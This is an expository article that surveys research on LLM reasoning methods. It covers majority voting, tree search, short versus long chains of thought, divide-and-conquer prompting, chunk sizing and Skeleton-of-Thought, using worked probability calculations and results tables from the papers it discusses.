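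Clustered errors have the opposite effect when a task is split into parts. Suppose the model gets each part of an easy text right 99% of the time and each part of a hard text right 91% of the time, and half of the texts are easy. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all ten parts are right rises from 60% to 65%, because more of the errors fall in texts that would have failed anyway.

The imperfect checker in the third row accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the program returns the first answer it accepts. Since wrong answers are more common to begin with, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

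(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

With five attempts, there is also a 7% chance that the checker accepts none of them, which lowers the overall chance of accepting a correct answer to 61%. Even unlimited attempts can't raise it above 66%, so any further improvement has to come from a better checker or generator.

A tree search succeeds only if it keeps a good state at every level, so the success rates of its levels multiply, like those of the steps in a chain. For example, a tree might have three levels and keep one state at each, chosen from five candidates that each independently have a 30% chance of being good. At least one candidate is good about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so with a perfect evaluator the search succeeds 0.83³ of the time, or about 58%. If the evaluator picks a good candidate only 90% of the time when there is one, the success rate falls to 0.58 × 0.9³, or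 about 42%.

### Voting at every step

When no checker is available, a program can choose an answer by vote, provided the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Their program makes separate calls for each move and samples answers until one leads every other by k votes.

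To calculate the worst case, they assume that all wrong replies agree on the same wrong move. If a single reply is right with probability p, the vote then picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.95 and k = 3, this is about 99.985%. Ten such steps all succeed about 99.9% of the time, compared with 60% without voting. With p = 0.99, the formula gives about a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million steps, without an error for k = 3, and 99% for k = 4.

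Meyerson and colleagues' system completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. But voting lowers accuracy when the replies tend to agree on a wrong answer. If p is 0.4 and all wrong replies agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right move from 40% to 23%. To reduce such shared errors, the system discards replies with warning signs such as a badly formatted answer, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.

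Voting did not reduce the number of sequential steps, because each move had to wait for the one before it. The method also relied on the task already being divided into single moves.

### What does a faulty merge cost?

If ten parts are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A single merge that works 90% of the time lowers the chance of a right answer to 54%. Merging the parts in pairs takes nine merges, and if each of these also worked 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.60 × 0.9⁹, or about 23%. Pairwise merging is therefore worthwhile only if combining two results is much more reliable than combining ten.

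Extra attempts at a merge help less if they share an error. In the sorting run that Besta and colleagues print, all ten failed merges left out at least one of the 1s, so neither voting nor perfect checking could have picked out a correct list among them.

In the country example, one wrong call in Graph of Thoughts or Branch-Solve-Merge makes the final count wrong, unless errors cancel out. If each call is right 95% of the time, all eight Graph of Thoughts calls are right 66% of the time, and all six Branch-Solve-Merge calls are right 74% of the time. A single call that counted the whole text correctly more than 74% of the time would beat both.

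The tree succeeds if at least one count is right and the vote selects it. If each call counts the whole text correctly 30% of the time, regardless of the plan, at least one of four counts is right 76% of the time. If the vote then selected the right count 95% of the time, the tree would be right 72% of the time, close to Branch-Solve-Merge. But the model more or less has to count the countries again to recognize the right count. If the vote succeeded only half the time, the tree would be right 38% of the time.

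Even a perfect merge can't correct errors in its inputs. In the printed counting run, all nine merge attempts added the numbers correctly, but the final result was still one Argentina and one Italy short because the best counts of the first two passages had omitted them.

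## When does a task need steps in sequence?

A written solution lists its steps in order even if the task does not require that order. To find out whether it does, one has to ask why a step would have to wait for an earlier one.

In an ordered task, each step needs the result of the one before it. In a treasure hunt, for example, each clue gives the location of the next. Ten players can't finish the hunt any sooner than one, because nobody knows where to look for the fifth clue until someone has read the fourth.

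In a search task, each step may be easy, but the right first step depends on what comes later. Suppose a cashier has coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents and must pay out 30 cents with as few coins as possible. Starting with 10 takes three coins in total, while starting with 25, which looks better at first, takes six. The cashier has to look ahead to discover this, although two people could try the two starts at the same time.

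Some tasks look sequential only because of how they are worded. Suppose Tom has 12 marbles and, over four games, wins 5, loses 3, wins 8 and loses 4. One person can add up the first two games (+2) while another adds up the last two (+4), and adding both results to 12 gives 18. If Tom doubled his marbles in one of the games, the order would matter.

Many tasks need both order and search. In the Game of 24, a player has to search for a good first equation, but can't write the second equation on any path until the first is in place. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) explains that classical planning theory makes a similar distinction between reasoning about single actions, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes, and reasoning about which states a planner can reach.

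### One long chain or many short ones?

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) studies the effect of replacing one long chain of thought with many short ones. Each short chain is a separate attempt at the whole problem, and a vote or a check then picks an answer. The results therefore don't cover methods that divide a problem into parts.

In this graph task, the model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points, a starting point s, and two targets, t₁ and t₂. It has to name the one target that is connected to s, so a random guess is right half the time.

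The first result compares chains of a fixed length with a chain that can grow with the graph. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so its computation before each token has limited depth. Earlier work showed that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can closely approximate a transformer. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, however large the input, and can contain gates that output the majority of their inputs. A chain of fixed length repeats such a circuit a fixed number of times, and a vote among the chains adds one majority gate, so the whole procedure is still in TC⁰.

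Finding connections in a graph is probably too hard for TC⁰ circuits. It is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the input's size. The theorem assumes that TC⁰ does not contain all of L. If so, there are graphs on which a vote over fixed-length chains does hardly better than a coin flip, even if the number of chains grows polynomially with the graph's size. A single chain of polynomial length can solve every case by carrying out a breadth-first search.

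The assumption was a widely held but unproved conjecture in 2025. A proof would make the theorem unconditional, while a disproof would remove its argument against short chains. The paper's second result does not use this conjecture.

For the second result, Mirtaheri and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of queries, each of which returns the neighbors of one point. As in the treasure hunt, the task is to follow a path. The simplest graph has two separate paths of L points each, with s at one end of one of them. Following the path from s takes at most L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time, because there is always some place along the two paths where it can't tell whether they continue side by side or cross over. For paths of 100 points, 99 queries are enough, but 49 are no better than guessing.

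The other type of graph, called a bridge graph, adds search. It has d intersections in a row, and each is connected to the next by a short path of length l and a long one of length 2l. From the intersection, the two look the same. The shortest route has ld steps, but only a lucky explorer will take it. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove two bounds for methods that explore outward from s, for any δ between 0 and 1:

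- With (1 + δ) · 2ld queries, some method succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2).
- With (1 − δ) · (3/2)ld queries or fewer, every method succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−3dδ²/4).

With 200 intersections, l = 3 and δ = 0.2, the shortest route has 600 steps. An attempt with 720 queries is right at most 50.2% of the time, although that is enough queries to follow the whole shortest route. An attempt with 1,440 queries is right at least 98.2% of the time. If the shorter attempts were independent, a vote would need about 7,500 of them to be right even two times in three.

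These bounds apply to language models only if their chains of thought work like a series of queries. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no proof, so they also trained small transformers on bridge graphs with up to five levels. Some models learned from examples of the shortest route, and others from records of a depth-first search that included wrong turns.

On the deepest graphs, the models trained on searches found a valid route every time. Those trained on shortest routes scored 0.0%, because they could not identify the short path or recover from a wrong turn. Random exploration would take the shortest route through such a graph once in 768 attempts. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one success would require about 2,300 attempts, while the model that had learned to search needed a single chain.

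Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a smaller graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting over as many as 64 chains helped little below that length, but became useful once individual chains had a reasonable chance of success.

The theory leaves open whether calls that share results could do better. On a path with eight links, a first round of calls could join neighboring links into stretches of two, a second could join these into stretches of four, and a third could complete the path. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, though it requires more total work. Independent attempts can't do this because they don't use each other's results.

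### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested ordered steps without any search. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns common words numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It didn't have to plan or know any facts.

Most of the models they tested got the first turn almost perfectly right when they had to answer directly. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being free of errors after 15 turns. If a model is right with a constant probability p at each step and can't correct itself, it reaches a success rate s over a length of

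H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. A small improvement per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

But p did not stay constant. When Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, the model made more new mistakes. They counted an update as a mistake only if the model had added incorrectly to its previous total. An error can therefore make the total wrong and also make later errors more likely. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did not have this problem. For other models, removing older turns from the prompt helped. Methods that pass only the current state to each call, as Tree of Thoughts does in the Game of 24, have the same protection.

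Sinha and colleagues also tested whether voting could replace written reasoning. In each turn, the model Gemma 3 12B either wrote out its steps or gave many direct answers, and a program picked the most common one. Both methods used about the same number of tokens. With two words per turn, voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer and far worse than written reasoning.

Meyerson and colleagues' program completed more than a million moves by voting on each one, but the model usually got those single moves right. In the running total, each direct answer had to combine two lookups and two additions without writing down anything in between, and more votes don't supply the missing intermediate results.

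The order of steps in the running total task depends on how a person presents the words. The model has to wait for words that arrive one turn at a time, but it can add the numbers in any order if all the words arrive together. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory learn to add them in parallel. In practice, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models of the time could not handle more than six words at once without written reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, at an accuracy of at least 80%.

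To make the task harder to shortcut, they replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices to multiply. Unlike a sum, a product of matrices can change if two of them are swapped. Without written reasoning, the models failed to multiply even two matrices. Yet this task doesn't need a single long sequence either, because the model can group the matrices in any way that keeps their order. It could multiply eight of them as four pairs, then two pairs, then one.

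### Why do short attempts sometimes win?

Math problems give less consistent results. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to keep to a length given in the prompt, such as 512 or 3,600 tokens. They could then compare one longer chain with a majority vote over several shorter ones at the same total number of tokens. Voting improved scores, in some cases by more than 10%, but the longer chain almost always scored higher.

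In one of their examples, a longer chain led to the right answer. The problem comes down to finding the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. With 512 tokens, the model made two sign errors that happened not to affect the result, but then wrote the sum as 391,600 and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it found the correct sum, 291,600, worked through the square root in small steps and answered 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were also about twice as frequent in long chains as in short ones.

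Ma, He and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which normally writes a long section of exploratory thinking before its solution. They replaced this section with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to the solution. With a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on problems from the AMC, an American math competition, compared with 28.9% with its usual thinking.

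Part of this difference comes from how Ma and colleagues enforced the limit. If the model was still thinking when it ran out of tokens, they cut it off and made it answer immediately. Aggarwal and Welleck found that such cutoffs waste much of a short budget. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, their model trained to finish in time scored 20 to 25 points higher than one that was cut off. The models differ in size, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a model trained to think briefly would be a stronger baseline than the one Ma and colleagues used.

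In the short attempts, the model still wrote out its solution step by step and skipped only the exploratory thinking before it. A few hundred tokens may hold every step of a correct solution to a competition problem, but a chain that is too short can't succeed on a path with hundreds of points. With a limit of about 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on math problems when the model had only one attempt. Skipping the thinking did better when the model had two or more attempts and only one had to be right.

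How much those extra attempts are worth depends on how a program chooses among them. Ma and colleagues compared several methods on the AMC and the AIME, a harder competition:

| Test and token limit | Thinking | Any attempt right | Majority vote | Most confident answer | Vote weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Yes | 73.33% | 43.33% | 40.00% | 46.67% |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Skipped | 77.30% | 46.67% | 20.00% | 50.00% |
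| AIME 2025, 3,500 | Yes | 40.00% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 30.00% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | Skipped | 53.73% | 33.33% | 20.00% | 33.33% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Yes | 92.50% | 77.50% | 65.00% | 77.50% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Skipped | 95.00% | 77.50% | 57.50% | 85.00% |

On AIME 2025, skipping the thinking led by almost 14 points with a perfect checker, but by only about three with a majority vote. Three points is about one problem, since the AIME has 30 problems a year. When the program chose the most confident answer, skipping the thinking did worse on all three tests.

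In formal theorem proving, a program called Lean can reliably check every proof. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, many short attempts matched full-length thinking with about a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the waiting time. Programming was an exception. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so voting could not be used to select one, and the selection had to rely on the model's confidence. Skipping the thinking also saved few tokens on programming tasks.

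The two papers also control for different things. Aggarwal and Welleck fixed the total number of tokens, whereas Ma and colleagues often compared methods by waiting time, measured by the longest single attempt. On a set of olympiad problems, their short attempts scored 55.79%, compared with 54.1% for full thinking, and took a ninth of the time. That helps when speed matters, but it doesn't show that the short attempts used fewer tokens in total.

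### When is a chain enough?

In a task with many steps, a model has to choose each one. *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a chain of thought works well when a simple rule is enough to find the next step, and that tree search helps when no such rule is known. The paper examines six tasks, from grade-school math to Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks.

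Grade-school math is the clearest case for a chain of steps. In 49 of 50 GSM8K problems, a solver could always find an equation with only one unknown, solve it and move on to the next. The problems averaged about three steps, each involving about two quantities. Tree search with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped little because there were few alternatives to explore.

Writing out the steps also made the task easier to learn. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on versions of one word problem about animals in a zoo. The model learned more from 1,000 examples with worked steps than from 10,000 with only the final answer.

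The next task looks as if it needs a search. Given a list of numbers, the model has to choose the ones with the highest sum without taking two neighbors. For 3, 5, 4, the largest number is a bad start, since 3 + 4 beats 5. A list of 20 numbers has about a million possible selections, but nobody has to try them all. If bᵢ is the best sum available from position i to the end of the list and aᵢ is the number at that position, then

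bᵢ = max(aᵢ + bᵢ₊₂, bᵢ₊₁)

For the list 3, 5, 4, working backward gives 4, then 5, then 7. Each step needs only two earlier results, so a short chain solves a problem that seemed to require looking ahead.

However, the chain has to state those results where the model needs them. In one version of the prompt, the worked examples compared two sums without first restating the numbers in them, and this did no better than asking for the answer directly. Writing out every value before the comparison raised accuracy by more than 20% in many cases.

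In air travel planning, the model has to find a route between two cities using direct flights. To write the route as a short chain, it needs the next city for every combination of current city and destination, almost 45,000 in all for the 212 cities in the test. In a tree search, the model needs only the direct flights from each city, and an ordinary program keeps track of the cities already visited. With GPT-3.5, the tree search did slightly better than the chain for large cities and much better for mid-sized ones.

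The Game of 24 has no known simple rule for telling which first equation will lead to 24. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,200 solved games, and it failed all 100 test games, whether it wrote out a chain of steps or answered directly. They suspect that the difficulty is fundamental, because a generalized version with any number of inputs and any target includes a problem that computer scientists consider hard to solve efficiently. This explains why a short chain struggles, but it doesn't prove that no model could learn the game, since a program can try every possibility when there are only four numbers.

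Tree search also worked better with smaller steps. When the model chose two numbers in one step and the operation to apply to them in the next, it solved substantially more games. It overlooked fewer possible equations and made fewer mistakes about which numbers remained.

A model can sometimes run a search itself, without a separate program. Kang and colleagues also had the model write out the breadth-first search for flights as one long chain, including the list of cities still to visit. GPT-3.5 did about as well this way as when a program ran the search, but GPT-4 did noticeably worse, especially without a worked example. The small transformers that solved every bridge graph also searched within a single chain. The chains that fail on these tasks are the short ones, where the model has to pick the right path at the first attempt.

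## When does it pay to solve parts separately?

Splitting a task among separate LLM calls makes sense when the parts do not need each other's results, each part is easier than the whole, and merging the results is easier than solving the task directly. For example, two people can count the words in a book faster than one because neither needs the other's count, each counts only half the book, and adding the two totals is quick.

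Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, derive the conditions on parts and merging from a simple formula. Suppose a model splits a problem correctly with probability d, merges the results correctly with probability m, and solves the w parts correctly with probabilities u₁ to u_w. If every step has to succeed, the chance of a right answer is

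d × m × u₁ × u₂ × … × u_w

Let u₀ be the chance of solving the whole problem in one go. No factor can be greater than 1, so the product can exceed u₀ only if d × m and each of the u's also exceed u₀.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a gain. Suppose the model solves the whole problem 60% of the time, always splits it correctly, solves each part 90% of the time and merges correctly 95% of the time. The chance of a right answer is then 62% with four parts, slightly better than solving the problem directly, but falls to 56% with five, which is worse.

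The paper also applies the condition on parts to those that the program splits again, but those parts don't need to meet it. A model that fails on lists of 90 words and lists of 45 words may still handle both if the program keeps halving them until each piece has five or six words.

Finding the largest number in a list meets all the conditions, because the answer is the larger of the two halves' largest numbers. Finding the median doesn't, because the medians of the two halves don't determine the median of the whole list, and the merge has to go back to the numbers. A part can also be harder to solve than the whole. In a word-by-word translation, the model has to translate "bank" without the rest of the sentence, which would have shown whether it meant a river bank.

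### When does a split hide a contradiction?

Suppose the second paragraph of a ten-paragraph text says that a bridge opened in 1998, and the ninth says that a truck damaged it in 1995. A model that checks each paragraph in a separate call will miss the contradiction, because each paragraph is consistent by itself. The merge step will miss it too if it receives only ten verdicts of "consistent".

The program could have the model check every pair of paragraphs instead. Ten paragraphs form 45 pairs, so the model would read 90 paragraphs rather than 10. It would still miss contradictions that involve three paragraphs, such as Ann being older than Ben, Ben older than Carla, and Carla older than Ann.

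Checking a summary against its source is easier to split, because a model can usually check each sentence without the others. *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a plane crash. The summary claims that investigators recovered a video of the flight's final moments, but in the source, the prosecutor says he is not aware of any video. A model missed this contradiction when it checked the whole summary at once, but found it when it checked one sentence at a time.

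### What can divide-and-conquer prompting solve?

Zhang and colleagues analyze a method with the same three stages as Branch-Solve-Merge, in which each part is a smaller version of the original task. If the parts are still too large, the program can have the model split them again.

Their theory compares TC⁰, the class of circuits with a fixed number of layers from Mirtaheri and colleagues' theorem, with the class NC¹. In NC¹ circuits, each gate has only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a constant number of layers. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. When the paper appeared in 2024, most researchers believed NC¹ was larger, but nobody had proved it.

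The main theorem places the methods in this order, from less to more powerful:

direct prompting with a fixed-length prompt ⊂ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ divide-and-conquer prompting

Zhang and colleagues prove the last step with the problem of deciding whether a small binary tree occurs inside a larger one, where each node has one of two colors. This is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a method that solves it can solve the others after a simple translation. The program splits the small tree into its left and right branches and finds every place where each branch occurs in the large tree. It then merges the results by finding nodes that have the same color as the small tree's root and whose two children match the two branches. Each call does a limited amount of work, but the program can make as many rounds of calls as the tree requires.

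However, the proof has a gap. The limit on direct prompting applies to models that store each internal number with a fixed number of digits, while the divide-and-conquer construction lets the number of digits grow slowly with the input. If direct prompting is allowed the same growth, its known limit is TC⁰ itself, and the proof shows an advantage for divide-and-conquer only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

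In principle, a chain of thought can solve everything that divide-and-conquer can, because a model could write the split, the solution to each part and the merge in one long reply. Separate calls can therefore help only by making mistakes less likely or saving time.

### Do shorter contexts explain the gain?

Zhang and colleagues argue that separate calls reduce mistakes because the model works with a shorter context. The context of a token is everything before it, meaning the prompt and the reply so far. Let C be the length of the prompt and r₁ to r_k the lengths of the model's solutions to k parts. If the model writes all the solutions in one reply, the average context per token is

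C + (r₁ + … + r_k − 1) / 2

If it writes each solution in a separate call with a prompt of the same length, the average is

C + [r₁(r₁ − 1) + … + r_k(r_k − 1)] / [2(r₁ + … + r_k)]

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and ten solutions of 200 tokens each, the average falls from about 2,000 tokens to about 1,100.

Solving parts separately shortens the context much less when the solutions are short compared with the prompt. If the model compares five sentences with a 1,000-token article and writes 50 tokens about each, the average context falls only from about 1,125 tokens to 1,025. A 9% shorter context seems unlikely to make much difference to accuracy.

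The link between long contexts and mistakes also comes from earlier research, and the paper does not test it separately. Separate calls may also help because they keep the model from seeing its own earlier mistakes. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, seeing earlier mistakes made further ones more likely.

### Multiplying numbers and checking facts

Zhang and colleagues predict from the theory that divide-and-conquer helps when a task is too hard for direct prompting and has many independent parts where models tend to make mistakes. They expect it to help with multiplying long numbers and checking facts, but not with planning or with addition, which is easy enough for direct prompting.

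To multiply two long numbers, the program has the model cut each in half. For 1,234 × 5,678, the halves are 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. Four separate calls work out 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. The merge shifts and adds them:

672 × 10,000 + (936 + 1,904) × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, solving the parts of a multiplication separately came closer to the correct digits than direct prompting, chain of thought, self-consistency and least-to-most prompting did. For addition, no method was significantly better than direct prompting. The researchers supplied the multiplication rule themselves, so the test doesn't show that a model would find it.

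They also had the models look for errors in summaries from HaluEval, a collection that includes summaries with invented facts, and in articles that GPT-4 had expanded from one-sentence scientific claims in the SciFact dataset. Each article was paired with a research paper's abstract as evidence. In the GPT-4 results below, precision is the share of flagged texts that contained an error, recall is the share of faulty texts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

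| Method | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: F1 | Articles: precision | Articles: recall | Articles: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 93.4% | 48.8% | 64.1 | 94.4% | 54.6% | 69.2 |
| Chain of thought | 90.1% | 58.7% | 71.1 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 74.0 |
| Self-consistency | 90.4% | 59.0% | 71.4 | 100% | 54.0% | 70.1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 75.5% | 64.3% | 69.4 | 88.9% | 68.5% | 77.3 |
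| Least-to-most | 90.7% | 60.4% | 72.5 | 85.2% | 64.7% | 73.6 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 85.4% | 70.0% | 76.9 | 76.7% | 86.1% | 81.1 |

Divide-and-conquer found more of the faulty texts than any other method, but it also raised more false alarms than most. This is expected when a single suspicious sentence is enough to flag a text. If a model wrongly flags 3% of correct sentences, a correct text of ten sentences has a 26% chance of a false alarm. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which does more harm, a missed error or a false alarm.

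Divide-and-conquer had a much larger advantage with the weaker model. On the summaries, GPT-3.5 was right 75.6% of the time with divide-and-conquer and 64.9% with the next best method, compared with 79.0% and 77.1% for GPT-4. Self-consistency was hardly better than a single chain on the summaries, so more sampling alone would probably not have produced the gain. It is less certain that the gain came from separate calls, because the published checking prompt has the model go through "a set of statements" one by one, so some calls may have covered several sentences.

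### How large should each part be?

Smaller parts are usually easier to solve, but they require more calls. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, offer a way to calculate the tradeoff. (The paper appeared in a journal as *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2025).) Suppose the input has n tokens, each part has m tokens, and every call repeats L tokens of instructions. There are n/m calls, so the total number of tokens the model reads is

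(n/m) × (L + m) = n × (L/m + 1)

If the input is 2,000 tokens and the instructions are 500, a single call processes 2,500 tokens. Splitting the input into 500-token parts raises the total to 4,000, because each call repeats the instructions, and 100-token parts raise it to 12,000. A user who pays per token therefore saves money with larger parts.

The calculation changes if the cost of a call grows with the square of its length. This can happen with long inputs, because a standard transformer relates each token to all the earlier ones. The total cost is then proportional to

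(n/m) × (L + m)² = n × (L²/m + 2L + m)

which is lowest when m = L. In the example, the cheapest parts would have 500 tokens, the same length as the instructions.

Waiting time also depends on how many calls can run at once. If p calls can run at once, all the calls finish in n/(m × p) rounds, rounded up, and each round takes about as long as one call.

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions by having Llama 3 8B, running on a laptop, count the digits in a random string of 200 letters and digits. Each call counted the digits in one part without writing out its reasoning, and a program added up the counts. Smaller parts gave more accurate totals but used more tokens. The researchers calculated the wait for parallel calls from the times of individual calls, without running them in parallel. With up to four calls at once, the calculated wait was shortest for parts of 50 characters, as predicted,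 because the string then takes exactly four calls.

Making the parts slightly smaller can make the wait much longer. The table shows predictions for sorting 200 numbers with four calls running at a time, assuming each call takes time proportional to the size of its part.

| Numbers per part | Calls | Rounds | Relative wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
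| 50 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| 67 | 3 | 1 | 67 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

With parts of 40 numbers, the fifth call runs alone in a second round, leaving three of the four parallel slots unused. Waiting times for Llama 3 70B followed the same uneven pattern. On the counting task, GPT-4 Turbo took about as long for a short string as for a long one, so splitting did not save time. Using many parallel calls slightly lengthened the wait, since the program has to wait for the slowest call.

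Smaller parts don't always reduce errors either. In another test, the model had to find the passcode to a particular object, such as a red door, in a long text full of passcodes to similar objects. The program cut the text into overlapping chunks, so that each sentence appeared whole in at least one, and took the most common answer. The model was more likely to overlook the passcode in a long chunk. But it sometimes reported a wrong passcode when a chunk didn't contain the right one, and cutting the text into smaller chunks created more chunks like that. If it did this 5% of the time, 40 such chunks would produce about two false answers. Llama 3 8B gave false answers even with very short chunks, so it did best with medium-sized ones. Llama 3 70B rarely gave them and generally did better with smaller chunks.

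### Combining separate and dependent parts

Solving chunks separately can fail when clues in different chunks depend on each other, even if the model never overlooks a relevant sentence. Suppose the question is what A equals, and three chunks contain the clues "A = B", "B = C" and "C = 100". A call given only the question and the last clue has no information linking C to A.

Chen and colleagues solve this by searching all the chunks several times. The first round finds A = B. The program adds this clue to every prompt in the second round, which finds B = C, and the third round finds C = 100. After each round, one more call tries to answer the question. With ten chunks, this takes 33 calls, but only six have to run one after another.

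The program could also go through the chunks in order and pass on each clue as soon as the model finds it. This takes 11 calls if the clues appear in the right order and 33 if they appear in reverse, but the calls must run one after another. In tests with Qwen2 72B, the parallel version cost more in total but finished sooner when enough calls could run at once.

In this design, people planned the rounds in advance. Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies, by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, instead lets the model decide which parts have to wait. The model first judges whether it can solve the problem directly. If not, it lists smaller problems and labels them P-1, P-2 and so on. A problem that needs the result of an earlier one includes that problem's label, as in "Reverse the list: {P-1}", and the program fills in the result once it is available. Problems that don't refer to each other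 can run in parallel. The model can split each problem further, and a merge call combines the results at every level.

For example, the model can look up two towns separately to find out whether they are in the same country. But to find out who the Sultan of Brunei's brother married, it has to identify the sultan, then the brother, then the spouse.

The calls that solve the parts don't receive the original problem, so each description must include all the data needed to solve that part. In one run, the model wrote an instruction to replace each word with its length but left out the words. The merge prompt includes the original problem and lets the model correct mistakes, and in this run the model solved the whole problem during the merge. The formula at the start of this section assumes that every part has to be right, so it doesn't apply when the merge can repair faulty parts.

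The main test was to pick out a given letter, such as the second, from each word in a list and write the letters in order. For this task, the parts are independent. With Llama 3 70B, 100 lists of each length, and prompts whose worked examples came from other kinds of tasks, the results were as follows:

| Words in the list | Merges correct | Directly solved parts correct | Final answers correct |
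|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 97% | 93% |
| 10 | 99% | 93% | 85% |
| 20 | 96% | 92% | 71% |
| 50 | 93% | 92% | 42% |
| 70 | 85% | 93% | 28% |
| 90 | 81% | 90% | 11% |

The model split every list correctly. On the longest lists, it solved nine out of ten parts, but there were so many parts and merges that only 11% of the final answers were right. When the worked examples came from the same task, the share of correct final answers on 90-word lists rose to 45%.

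Splitting began to outperform chain of thought with self-consistency somewhere between 10 and 20 words. In a second task, the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, so the reversal depended on the lengths. Splitting began to outperform on this task between five and seven words. On shorter lists, the extra steps were not worth the risk of additional errors.

The splitting method achieved its advantage on long lists with less computation. For 100 lists of 90 words, it generated about 290,000 tokens and took 5.8 hours, compared with 1.1 million tokens and 21.3 hours for the baseline. These times don't include any speedup from parallel calls. The baseline used 22 calls per list to sample and compare several answers, so splitting would compare less favorably on speed with a single chain of thought.

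### How much time does parallel writing save?

Skeleton-of-Thought aims to save time by expanding the points of an answer in parallel calls. Its prompts specify three to ten points and only one or two sentences on each. In *Skeleton-of-Thought*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested the method with 12 models on 80 questions of different types.

The often-quoted speed-up of 2.69 times comes from a single question, on which Vicuna-33B's response time fell from 43 to 16 seconds. Across all questions, the largest average speed-up for any model was 2.39 times, and eight of the 12 models were more than twice as fast on average. The averages for the nine open models are estimates based on how long models of the same size take to read and write texts of various lengths.

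Parallel calls can save this much time because a GPU spends most of the writing phase loading the model's weights from memory. It can use the same weights to write several points at once, so each additional point takes little extra time. On a busy server, other users' requests already fill this spare capacity. The points also need to be short. StableVicuna-13B gained little because it did not follow the instruction to be brief, and some of its points were as long as a normal answer.

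GPT-4 compared the answers with normal ones, seeing each pair in both orders. Ning and colleagues used two sets of grading prompts, which disagreed about how often the new answers were better (45.8% or 29.5% of the time) but agreed that they were at least as good in about 60% of cases. The results depended heavily on the type of question:

| Quality relative to normal answers | Types of question |
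|---|---|
| Relatively good | General advice, common sense, knowledge, roleplay, counterfactual |
| Relatively poor | Writing, rough numerical estimates, math, coding |

On the question types with good results, answers arrived between 1.89 and 2.33 times as fast on average. Math suffers because later steps need the details of earlier ones, which the separate calls don't share. Across all types except math and coding, the answers tended to be more varied and relevant but less coherent, which may explain the poor results on writing questions. The evaluation used no human judges because they would easily have recognized the format.

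To avoid these losses, Ning and colleagues added a router, a model that decides whether a question suits the method. If it doesn't, the question is answered in the normal way. Both GPT-4 and a small classifier with 120 million parameters worked well as routers. Quality recovered on math, coding, writing and estimates, and most models were still faster on average than when answering normally, though the speedup was smaller than without the router.

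## What happened when linear and graph plans were tried on the same tasks?

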